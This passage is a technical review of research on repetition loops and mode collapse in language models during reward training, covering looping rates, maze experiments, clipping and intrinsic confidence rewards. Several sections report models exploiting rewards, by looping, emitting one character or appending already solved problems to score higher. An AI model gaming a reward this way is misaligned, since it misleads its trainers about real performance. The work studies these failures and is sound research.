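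Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, treat looping as confinement of the model's internal state, and use "mode collapse" to mean this loss of variety within one text. They measure the correlation dimension of the path that the next-token probabilities follow as the text grows. This dimension describes how quickly the share of point pairs within a given distance of each other falls as that distance shrinks. Halving the distance halves the share if the path has dimension 1, like a line, and quarters it if the path has dimension 2, like a surface. The dimension drops sharply when text starts to loop.

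One experiment kept entropy constant by adjusting the temperature at every step. Qwen3-4B-Base still looped when the entropy target was low. At a target of 2 nats, exact loops were less common, but the text still reused templates and the dimension still fell. A gradual loss of entropy therefore can't be the whole cause of loops, and keeping per-token entropy up doesn't guarantee varied text.

When a model writes a token, its attention layers store a vector for later use. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also intervened on these vectors. They looked for directions in which the vectors barely changed from one token to the next, and damped the vectors' components along those directions. At temperature 0.7, the share of continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. With entropy held at 1 nat, it rose from 5% to 33%. Damping random directions worked less well, which suggests that the persistent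 directions help to sustain the collapse.

These percentages come from continuations of a single encyclopedia passage about Heidegger. "Avoided collapse" means that the dimension stayed above 8, so the method is partly evaluated by its own measure. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also warn that attractors are usually neither well defined nor directly observable in systems like language models. They can measure how much of the state space a model visits in a limited time, which is weaker than showing that the state would return after being disturbed.

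### How often reasoning models loop

Loops became less of a problem as models grew and developers tuned them on instructions, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. These are the shares of responses that looped under greedy decoding:

| Model | Looping responses |
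|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each model family, larger models looped less. Harder problems usually led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The Phi-4 models, which often looped after answering, were the exception.

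Higher temperatures removed most of this looping, but more of it remained in other studies. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained models to review stories and found that the loop rate fell from 14.5% under greedy decoding to 4.5% at temperature 1. Most of these loops repeated short review points within the model's reasoning. Models trained on the reviews without the reasoning nearly always finished their reviews. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops in numerical tasks also persisted at temperature 1.

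The OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher at any given temperature. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than QwQ-32B, so it must have learned some of those probabilities incorrectly.

Pipis and colleagues looked for the error in OpenThinker3's attempt at the letter-pairing problem, where it got stuck repeating how a word is formed. They sampled 50 continuations from just before the final loop at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the key insights. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the student.

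A second problem was to count the numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. From the first contradiction, all 50 of the teacher's continuations at temperature 0.7 recovered, compared with 19 of the student's. Later the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text up to that point, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck there too. A better model is less likely to start looping on its own, but it can still get stuck when it continues a text that is already muddled.

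Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from another model's solutions, already looped heavily before reinforcement learning, at a rate of 43%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the same model after a small amount of reinforcement learning, looped at almost the same rate, 45%. This is a single pair with light training, so the comparison can't show what longer reinforcement learning would do.

### Why an imperfect student goes back

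Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to a student model going back to restate the problem instead of taking the next step of a proof. Restating the problem is easier because it looks much the same every time, whereas the right next step depends on details that the student may not have learned.

Suppose the teacher goes back with probability p and otherwise takes the right step. There are n possible steps, each right equally often, and the student can't tell which one is right in a given case. It must therefore use the same probabilities every time: q₀ for going back and q₁ to qₙ for the steps. Its average training loss is:

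−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · Σ ln q_i

The loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each q_i = (1 − p)/n, the split assumed in the earlier example of a solver choosing among routes. Under greedy decoding, the student goes back whenever n is larger than (1 − p)/p. For example, if the teacher goes back 5% of the time and there are 20 other steps to choose from, the student gives each of those steps a probability of 0.0475 and going back a probability of 0.05, so it always goes back.

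The same formula explains what temperature can and can't do. Take the earlier case of five routes, where the student gives each one 0.14 and going back 0.3:

| Temperature | Chance of going back | Average returns before choosing a route | Chance that the route is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 408 | 20% |

At a higher temperature, the student gets out of the loop quickly but chooses a route no better than by guessing. It can succeed more often only by trying several routes, which makes its responses longer than the teacher's.

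A real transformer has access to its whole history, so it might detect that it keeps going back. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a maze called a star graph. A path leads from a start point to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. At each step, the walks in the training data moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Previous research had shown that models easily learn to follow a branch but have difficulty learning which one to take.

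The transformer looped between the start and the junction. With long branches, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy attempts, less than the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. Higher temperatures raised accuracy to about 20%, as the simple model predicts.

The training walks in that version never entered a wrong branch, so the model had no examples of trying another branch after a wrong one. When Pipis and colleagues added some wrong turns to the walks, accuracy at temperature 1 reached 72%. A perfect learner would have succeeded almost every time with the same token limit. The model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.7 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6.

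With shorter branches, which made the choice easier to learn, a 12-layer model was nearly always right and greedy decoding no longer produced loops. On a version of this task with more possible node labels, a 2-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per greedy attempt and a 1-layer model about 53 times, while the 12-layer model never did. This fits the finding that smaller reasoning models loop more, although nobody can list every possible next step of a real proof and check its probability, as was possible in this task.

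### Small errors that recur

Another version of the maze had nothing hard to learn. Each training walk followed a random branch to its end and started over if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favor the same branches each time it returned.

Under greedy decoding, these small errors caused loops. The model visited its most probable branch 11.8 times per attempt on average and found the goal only 44% of the time. At higher temperatures, accuracy was about 99%, and the walks were as long as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature works well here because the model's probabilities are nearly right and the loops come from greedy decoding, which turns a tiny difference in probability into a fixed choice.

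Self-reinforcement can't fully explain the recurring preference. The model's second choice was the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never adds the second choice to the text. Changing the training walks to slightly favor unvisited branches eliminated the greedy loops and raised accuracy to 100%.

Pipis and colleagues also used the maze to test where self-reinforcement comes from. When the training data contained no looping examples, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant or drifted down as it looped. When they replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the junction, that probability climbed toward 1 in most attempts as the loop continued. At temperature 0.2, in the version without wrong turns, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34 and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

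A loop can exist without self-reinforcement, and a very small share of looping text can teach a model to become more certain the longer it loops. This makes the data explanation more plausible for large models, since they are trained on a great deal of web text and some of it repeats, but it doesn't prove that they learn self-reinforcement this way. In the version with small recurring errors, looping examples had to make up 1% of the data to produce the effect, and even then it made little difference to overall performance.

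### What reward training starts with

A model can therefore have a strong tendency to loop before reward training begins. Reward training then strengthens or weakens that tendency, depending on how looped responses score.

Reward training can only act on loops that appear in its samples. At the 4.5% rate that *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* found at temperature 1, about 31% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one loop. If one response loops without answering and the other seven are correct, GRPO gives the looped response an advantage of −2.65, which should discourage looping. But if the model only loops at low temperatures, training at temperature 1 will rarely sample a loop, and users who choose a low temperature may still encounter loops. This could be why the Phi-4 pair looped equally often under greedy decoding, though Pipis and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

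Hard problems cause the most loops in most models, but they are less likely to provide this correction. All eight responses are most likely to be wrong on these problems, and then every advantage is zero. Pipis and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning the model is both student and teacher, because it learns from the best of its own attempts. If it can't identify what made those attempts succeed, it may again learn the easy steps better than the hard ones.

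If a response reaches the right answer and then starts to loop, a checker that accepts the answer and ignores the rest gives it the same reward as a clean response. In a group that also contains wrong answers, the looped response gets a positive advantage, so training makes the loop more likely along with the solution.

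## Experiments with constant and random rewards

A reward can narrow a policy by favoring some responses over others. Because the policy learns only from its own samples, it might also narrow even if the reward favored no response. To separate the two effects, researchers have trained models on rewards unrelated to response quality.

### Translation with a constant reward

The first clear test came from machine translation. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with the raw reward in place of the advantage. They simulated a model choosing one of 30,715 tokens, with starting scores from a trained translation model. Every token received a reward of 1, so the expected update was zero. Yet a single update lowered the mean entropy across 10,000 starting distributions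 from 2.9 to 2.85.

They also tried an informative reward, which gave 2 for one correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 updates, making the policy practically deterministic. But the correct token became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely.

In real German-to-English training, the reward was based on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The mean entropy of the system's output distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose almost as much, to 30.72. Choshen and colleagues therefore suspected that the gains came partly from the narrowing of the distribution, which they call the peakiness effect.

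### How sampling alone narrows a policy

Suppose a policy gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3. Both earn 1, and the learning rate is 1. If the policy samples A, the update raises the log-odds of A by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it samples B, the update lowers them by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The average change is zero:

0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0

The probability of A rises to 0.81 seven times in ten and falls to 0.37 the other three times. The average entropy after the update is 0.54 nats, down from 0.61. Most updates therefore raise the probability of the more likely token, but the less frequent updates that lower it are larger. In Choshen and colleagues' simulation, an update was likewise far more likely to raise the total probability of the top ten tokens than to lower it.

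As training continues, the log-odds move randomly, with no preferred direction. Updates are weaker when entropy is low, so the policy stays near a corner, where one token has almost all the probability, for a long time. If updates were small and the probability of A could only move between 0.001 and 0.999, one token would have a probability above 0.9 about 99% of the time in the long run.

This doesn't make the corner an attractor, because no average force pulls the policy back to it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* derives the average effect of random rewards on a two-token policy without clipping. For small updates, the expected change in entropy has the opposite sign to:

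1 + (1 − 2p) ln( p / (1 − p) )

The same condition holds for the constant reward. Entropy falls on average if p is between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises if p is outside that range, though under plain policy gradient the rise is extremely slow when p is near 0 or 1.

Random drift can be more permanent in other models of training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, consider correct answers that GRPO rewards equally. In their analysis, the average update leaves the ratio between these answers unchanged, but noise from small batches shifts it, much as chance changes the frequency of a gene in a small population. With nothing to restore variety, one answer eventually takes over for good, and an answer that starts with 70% of the probability has a 70% chance of being the one that does. This model has an absorbing corner and the two-token example does not,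 because the noise averages to zero in the probabilities here but in the log-odds there. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also compares GRPO's sampling noise to genetic drift, and estimates that it shrinks with the square root of the group size. Going from 8 to 32 responses per prompt would halve it.

### What a baseline changes

A baseline is an amount that training subtracts from the reward before each update. If every reward is 1 and the baseline is also 1, every update is zero and the drift stops. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, so a constant reward can't move the policy. Random rewards can still move it because they differ within a group.

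The baseline also matters when rewards are informative. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines on a choice among three options with fixed rewards. With a low baseline, most sampled options get a positive update, so the policy tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Such policies quickly became deterministic, sometimes settling on an inferior option. A high baseline makes the policy move away from what it just tried. When the baseline was the policy's expected reward, the policy reached the best option, though sometimes slowly.

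*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that an expected-reward baseline can ensure that natural gradient reaches the best policy even when it learns from samples. People usually add a baseline to reduce noise in the gradient, but the paper suggests that keeping the policy from committing too early may matter more.

In Choshen and colleagues' translation system, however, a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero stopped the model from learning at all. They took this as further evidence that the gains came from narrowing.

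### Do translation gains come from narrowing?

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison and got a different answer. They trained one system on more of the kind of text it already knew, and another on a new kind of text. These are the results for the new kind, where the model had more to learn:

| Training | Rise in the top token's probability | BLEU |
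|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| True reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| True reward with an average baseline | 95% | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 104% | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training compares several translations of each sentence, five in these experiments. The constant reward narrowed the policy most and left the BLEU score unchanged. That score probably comes from the model before this training, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores fell during it. A learning rate ten times lower prevented this drop but raised BLEU by only 0.09. The reward baseline also helped, contrary to what Choshen and colleagues had found.

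On familiar text, even the best method gained only about half a BLEU point. With so little to gain, a constant reward could easily look as good as the true one, which may explain the earlier result. The constant reward also hardly narrowed the policy in that setting, raising the top token's probability by 1%, compared with 25% for the true reward.

The reply refutes the claim that narrowing explains the gains, but the policy still narrowed in every policy gradient run. Narrowing may also help when the reward is informative. On the new kind of text, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 during training produced a narrower policy and a higher BLEU score (23.82) than sampling at 1.2 (21.58).

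### Random rewards and clipping

Language-model experiments with GRPO use random rewards instead of constant ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using a coin flip to decide the reward for each response. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. The model also narrowed to one style. The share of its answers containing Python code rose from 65% to 95.6%, although it could not run the code.

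Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and the runs no longer showed this pattern over 650 steps. They propose that clipping favors behaviors that are already common.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* explains how clipping affects training with random rewards. When rewards are coin flips, a token's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative, so the updates cancel on average, to first order, unless they are clipped.

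Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.95, a rare one has 0.01, and the clipping limits are 20% in each direction. Earlier updates on the same batch have raised the rare token's probability to 0.013, which is above the upper limit of 0.012. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping blocks the update. If its advantage is negative, the update goes through and lowers its probability, so on average the probability falls back. If the probability had fallen to 0.007, below the lower limit of 0.008, clipping would block further decreases and let increases through, so it would recover. The top token's probability can never reach its upper limit, because 20% above 0.95 is more than 1.

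For natural gradient, the first-order change in entropy is:

ΔH ≈ c · [ P_low · (S_low − H) − P_high · (S_high − H) ]

P_low and P_high are the probabilities of sampling a token beyond the lower and upper limits, respectively. S_low and S_high are the averages of −ln π for those tokens, and c is a positive constant. A token with probability 0.01 has a −ln π of 4.6, far above the entropy when one token dominates. S_low and S_high are then both greater than the entropy, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

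The proof assumes that one token is dominant, which with a vocabulary of 150,000 requires a top probability of about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof doesn't cover most of the remaining positions, which include those where several tokens are plausible. Still, the shape of the distribution clearly matters. In a model with random initial weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probability, entropy changed by less than 0.0001 during training on random rewards.

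The experiments on pretrained models agree with the theory. With coin-flip rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell when both limits were set at 20% and rose when only the lower limit was active. Small Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under symmetric limits, so the loss isn't specific to Qwen, although the large accuracy gains in Shao and colleagues' tests were mostly confined to Qwen models.

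*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, this time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two-token formula predicts the rise without clipping for lopsided policies. Choshen and colleagues' translation distributions were much broader, which fits with their entropy falling even without clipping.

A further test used true rewards and AdamW, the commonly used optimizer. The researchers made identical copies of partly trained models and gave each copy one update with a different combination of limits. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Together they lowered it by about 0.0009 nats, and such decreases could add up over a long run.

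### How much of entropy collapse does clipping explain?

Clipping explains most of the narrowing under random rewards, but only part of it under true rewards. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on true rewards, removing the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher, and removing the lower limit made it fall further. But entropy still fell without the upper limit, whereas under random rewards it had risen. An informative reward therefore narrows the policy by itself, as the gradient-flow theory predicts, and the upper limit adds to the effect.

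Clipping also has no effect until the policy differs from the one that generated the samples. With one update per batch, no token reaches a clipping limit, so any entropy collapse must have another cause. Shao and colleagues used one update per batch in two of their three methods for removing clipping.

Even with several updates per batch, clipping affects few tokens. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, it never affected more than 0.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculates that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and concludes that clipping provides no useful learning signal. But this comparison understates how much clipping could matter over many updates. The unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from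 a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth as large would have an equal total after about 300 updates.

The training runs are better evidence that clipping doesn't explain the accuracy gains, because accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of these gains as unresolved. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

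With true rewards, removing the upper limit seems to preserve useful variety. In the clipping study's runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average pass@32 on four mathematics tests was 53.5% with both limits and 58.5% without the upper one, while average accuracy was about 38% in both cases. Removing only the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard deviations for pass@32 were between 2.6 and 4.7 points, so the benefit of removing the upper limit is more convincing than the harm from removing the lower one.

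Removing both clipping limits can destabilize training, because clipping also keeps updates from becoming too large. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used random rewards without clipping to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed.

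## Experiments with rewards that repetition satisfies

Most rewards, unlike constant and random ones, carry some information about a response, but repetitive text can still score well on some of them. A policy trained on such a reward may start to loop because looping is one of the highest-scoring behaviors available.

### Why a loop can be the best response

An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own outputs or confidence, without correct answers. The usual argument for it is that models tend to be right more often when they are confident. One common version is the negative of the average per-token entropy over a response of T tokens:

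r = −(1/T) Σ H_t

The highest possible value is zero. Suppose a response has 100 ordinary tokens with 0.5 nats of entropy each, so its reward is −0.5. Now let it continue into a loop of 2,000 tokens, each with probability 0.999 and an entropy of 0.0079 nats. The average becomes:

(100 × 0.5 + 2,000 × 0.0079) / 2,100 ≈ 0.031

The reward rises to −0.031, 94% of the way to the maximum. Without the loop, the model would have to cut the entropy of its 100 ordinary tokens by a factor of 16 to get the same reward. The reward doesn't depend on whether those tokens solve the problem.

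GRPO strongly reinforces a looped response that scores higher than the rest of its group. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all score −0.5, the looped one gets an advantage of +2.65. If a checker marked the looped response wrong and the other seven right, its advantage would be −2.65.

Confidence rewards also keep changing the model for longer than right-or-wrong rewards do. Responses in a group almost never have the same average entropy, and GRPO magnifies small differences, so training keeps favoring the most confident response until all the responses in the group are practically identical.

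Other confidence rewards have different optima. Here are the scores of three typical responses, again with 0.5 nats per ordinary token:

| Reward | 10-token answer | 100-token solution | Same solution, then 2,000 looped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, negated | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| Average log probability | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| Total log probability | −5 | −50 | −66 |
| Probability | 0.007 | 2 × 10^−22 | 3 × 10^−29 |

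If the reward is averaged over tokens, adding near-certain tokens raises it by diluting the uncertain ones. Summing over tokens instead favors the shortest response, because each extra token can only lower the total.

### One character for every prompt

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested the entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Before training, the model already answered chat prompts with so much repetitive nonsense that it solved only 0.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They predicted that rewarding low entropy would trap it in repetition. After a few GRPO updates, it wrote the same character regardless of the prompt.

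This is a repetition loop, mode collapse and template collapse at once. It is also nearly absorbing, since identical responses produce no update.

The starting model alone didn't cause this result. Trained on correct answers, the same model reached 74.7% on GSM8K. With Zhao and colleagues' own intrinsic reward, self-certainty, it reached 71.1%. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's next-token distribution p_t:

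r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

Self-certainty can be higher at a position with several good options than inside a loop, even though the loop has lower entropy. Suppose five tokens split nearly all the probability evenly at one position, and the rest of the vocabulary gets one millionth, also spread evenly. The entropy is 1.6 nats and the self-certainty is 13.8. Now suppose that inside a loop the next token has probability 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 150,000 tokens. The entropy is only 0.02 nats, but the self-certainty is also lower, at 6.9. This happens because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly depends on how improbable the implausible tokens are.

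The larger Qwen2.5-3B didn't collapse immediately under the entropy reward. Over two epochs, it reached about the same peak accuracy with either reward. It then stayed near that peak under the self-certainty reward, but under the entropy reward its accuracy declined steadily and its responses grew longer.

Self-certainty can be exploited too. When a frozen copy of the base model computed the reward, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer at around step 100. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Like the loop in the example, the second problem was easy text that raised the average. This didn't happen when the current policy computed the reward. But Qwen2.5-7B, which already tended to move on to an unrelated problem after solving the first, did so more and more under the original training recipe. To train it stably, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify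 the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses per problem.

Two other runs used log probability as the reward. With total log probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly shrank and its accuracy fell. With average log probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses became too long and training destabilized. Because the runs used different models, the difference between them can't be attributed to the reward alone, but both results are in the direction predicted in the table.

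### Five rewards and three failures

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five intrinsic rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | How it scores a response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if its answer is the most common in the group | Slow decline |
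| Self-certainty | Average divergence from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of its token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Average entropy, negated | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of its tokens | Repetition |

The last three results again match the arithmetic. He et al. suggest that averaging would probably fix the bias toward short answers. It would, but their trajectory-level reward is that average, and it led to repetition.

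Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to it. A loop that fills the length limit before giving an answer gets no reward as long as the most common outcome is a real answer. The policy can still collapse onto a wrong answer. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer never changes and every update makes progress, the policy converges on that answer at a geometric rate. In the limit, it becomes the reference model restricted to responses with that answer. Dymetman's filtered model has the same form, except that it keeps responses with the right answer rather than the most common one.

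The proof treats each update as a step toward a KL-penalized optimum, although most of the runs had no KL penalty. The measured curves still look geometric. On one problem, with 1,024 responses per step, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39% at step 10, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. From step 20 on, the share of all other answers roughly halved every five or six steps.

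With the whole training set, training on majority-vote answers at first improved accuracy as much as training on true answers did. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable combination of settings, this happened after about 1,000 steps. An extreme test applied 1,024 updates to a single batch of responses, without recomputing the majority answers. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

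The policy collapsed sooner when more responses were sampled per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full epoch with 8 or fewer. A larger group of responses identifies the majority answer more reliably, so training also pushes the policy toward that answer more consistently.

He and colleagues attribute the collapse to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. In one experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using average log probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the answer was right.

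Training on wrong answers isn't enough to cause a collapse. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong, the policy became certain of those wrong answers and still improved on two competition benchmarks. The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They propose that a policy can memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That fits their explanation, but a doubling of such a small number is modest evidence that the policy went from memorizing answers to changing its general behavior.

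They conclude that collapse is inevitable for intrinsic rewards, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse in their tests, and the majority-vote rewards for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed more than 80% accurate throughout training. For the other four rewards, a KL penalty of strength 0.005 did not prevent collapse. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more when trained on true answers.

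### Two endings for the same reward

In code generation, averaged rewards have also produced the opposite failure, in which responses become much shorter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 6,753 programming problems. It compared self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and probability disparity, the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. All four are averages, yet in the main comparison responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With a reward for passing tests, they stayed at about 5,300.

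A reward that averages log probability over tokens doesn't directly reward short responses, but it does reward predictable ones. The model initially writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, at an average negative log probability of 1.05 nats. A program without the reasoning is far more predictable. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.21 nats, and words typical of reasoning were less than half as common. Responses also became somewhat more repetitive, with the study's repetition ratio rising from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under the test-based reward.

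The study's appendix reports that, with 16 responses per problem, the policies trained on the two entropy rewards and on probability disparity wrote responses that filled nearly all of the 8,192-token limit. With 8 or 12, their responses became short. This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, which also used 16 and reports short responses for all four rewards. The same reward therefore led to both long and short responses, but we can't say that the number of samples decides which.

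In the appendix, responses that filled the length limit scored better than short ones when the reward was average log probability. They averaged 0.006 nats of negative log probability, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the short responses from runs at three temperatures. A loop would produce such near-certainty over 8,000 tokens, although these runs tracked length and entropy, not repetition. The short program looks like a local maximum that is easier to reach from long reasoning, while the full-length filler is close to the true maximum. Accuracy in the full-length runs settled at 13.3% to 13.9%, so the models were still writing some working programs.

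Outputs ended up short rather than full-length when a KL penalty was added, but the penalty may not have caused the change, because runs without it also ended with short outputs in the temperature comparison. Such an effect would be surprising, since a loop incurs little KL penalty.

### Can a better reward undo the collapse?

The code study also switched partly collapsed policies to the test-based reward for 40 steps. This comes close to a direct test of how stable the collapsed state is. These are the accuracies they reached, compared with 15.4% for training on tests from the start:

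| Reward before the switch | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token-level entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 14.3% | 13.9%, falling to 12.9% |

Policies switched late from self-certainty or trajectory-level entropy did not recover within the 40 steps. Those switched late from the other two rewards nearly caught up with their early-switched counterparts, starting from an average negative log probability of only about 0.13 nats, although the study's main text concludes that policies switched late can't recover. The collapsed policies are therefore attractors under the intrinsic reward, but some stop being attractors when the reward changes. The policy that writes one character for every prompt would be much harder to recover, because its responses don't differ and a new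 reward couldn't favor some over others.

In some comparisons, the intrinsic rewards did worse than random rewards, which carry no information. With a longer training limit of 16,000 tokens, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% on recent programming problems after training on random rewards and 14.5% after training on the best intrinsic reward. Random rewards also beat all four intrinsic rewards on the 2024 AIME.

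Qwen3-4B was an exception. Training it on self-certainty raised its accuracy on the same programming problems to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for the test-based reward, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two rewards were about equal. The study attributes the exception to the model's greater capacity. Size alone doesn't seem to explain it, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model did collapse, and He and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

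### When an entropy reward works

The entropy reward has also produced substantial gains. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the negative average entropy to train six instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a control that rewarded only the correct answer format (AMC is an easier competition than the AIME):

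| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format reward | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Entropy reward | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

Across all the models and benchmarks, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, so formatting alone doesn't explain the gains. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the entropy reward also averaged slightly higher than majority voting and self-certainty, mainly because of its AIME scores.

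These results are consistent with the arithmetic, because a policy can only learn to loop from loops it samples. Prabhudesai and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which probably looped much less than Zhao and colleagues' base model, and sampled five responses per problem. If 0.1% of responses loop, only 0.5% of these groups of five contain a loop, compared with 21% if 4.5% of responses loop. In groups without a loop, the reward favors whichever ordinary solution the model is most confident in. A model that rarely loops can therefore gain accuracy for a while before loops, which score highest, appear often enough to dominate.

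The training sets were also small. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set of about 7,500 problems. The AIME set has 30 questions and the AMC set 83, within the range that He and colleagues found safe for majority voting. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B gained 11.1 points and the other five models gained at most 1.1, though some of those had little room to improve.

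A cap of 3,072 tokens and a weak KL penalty may have helped too, but probably not much, since 2,000 looped tokens are enough to bring the reward near its maximum. Prabhudesai and colleagues present sample solutions as evidence that training didn't lead to collapse or reward hacking, but a few good samples can't rule out loops elsewhere. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can fail badly when a model is confidently wrong.

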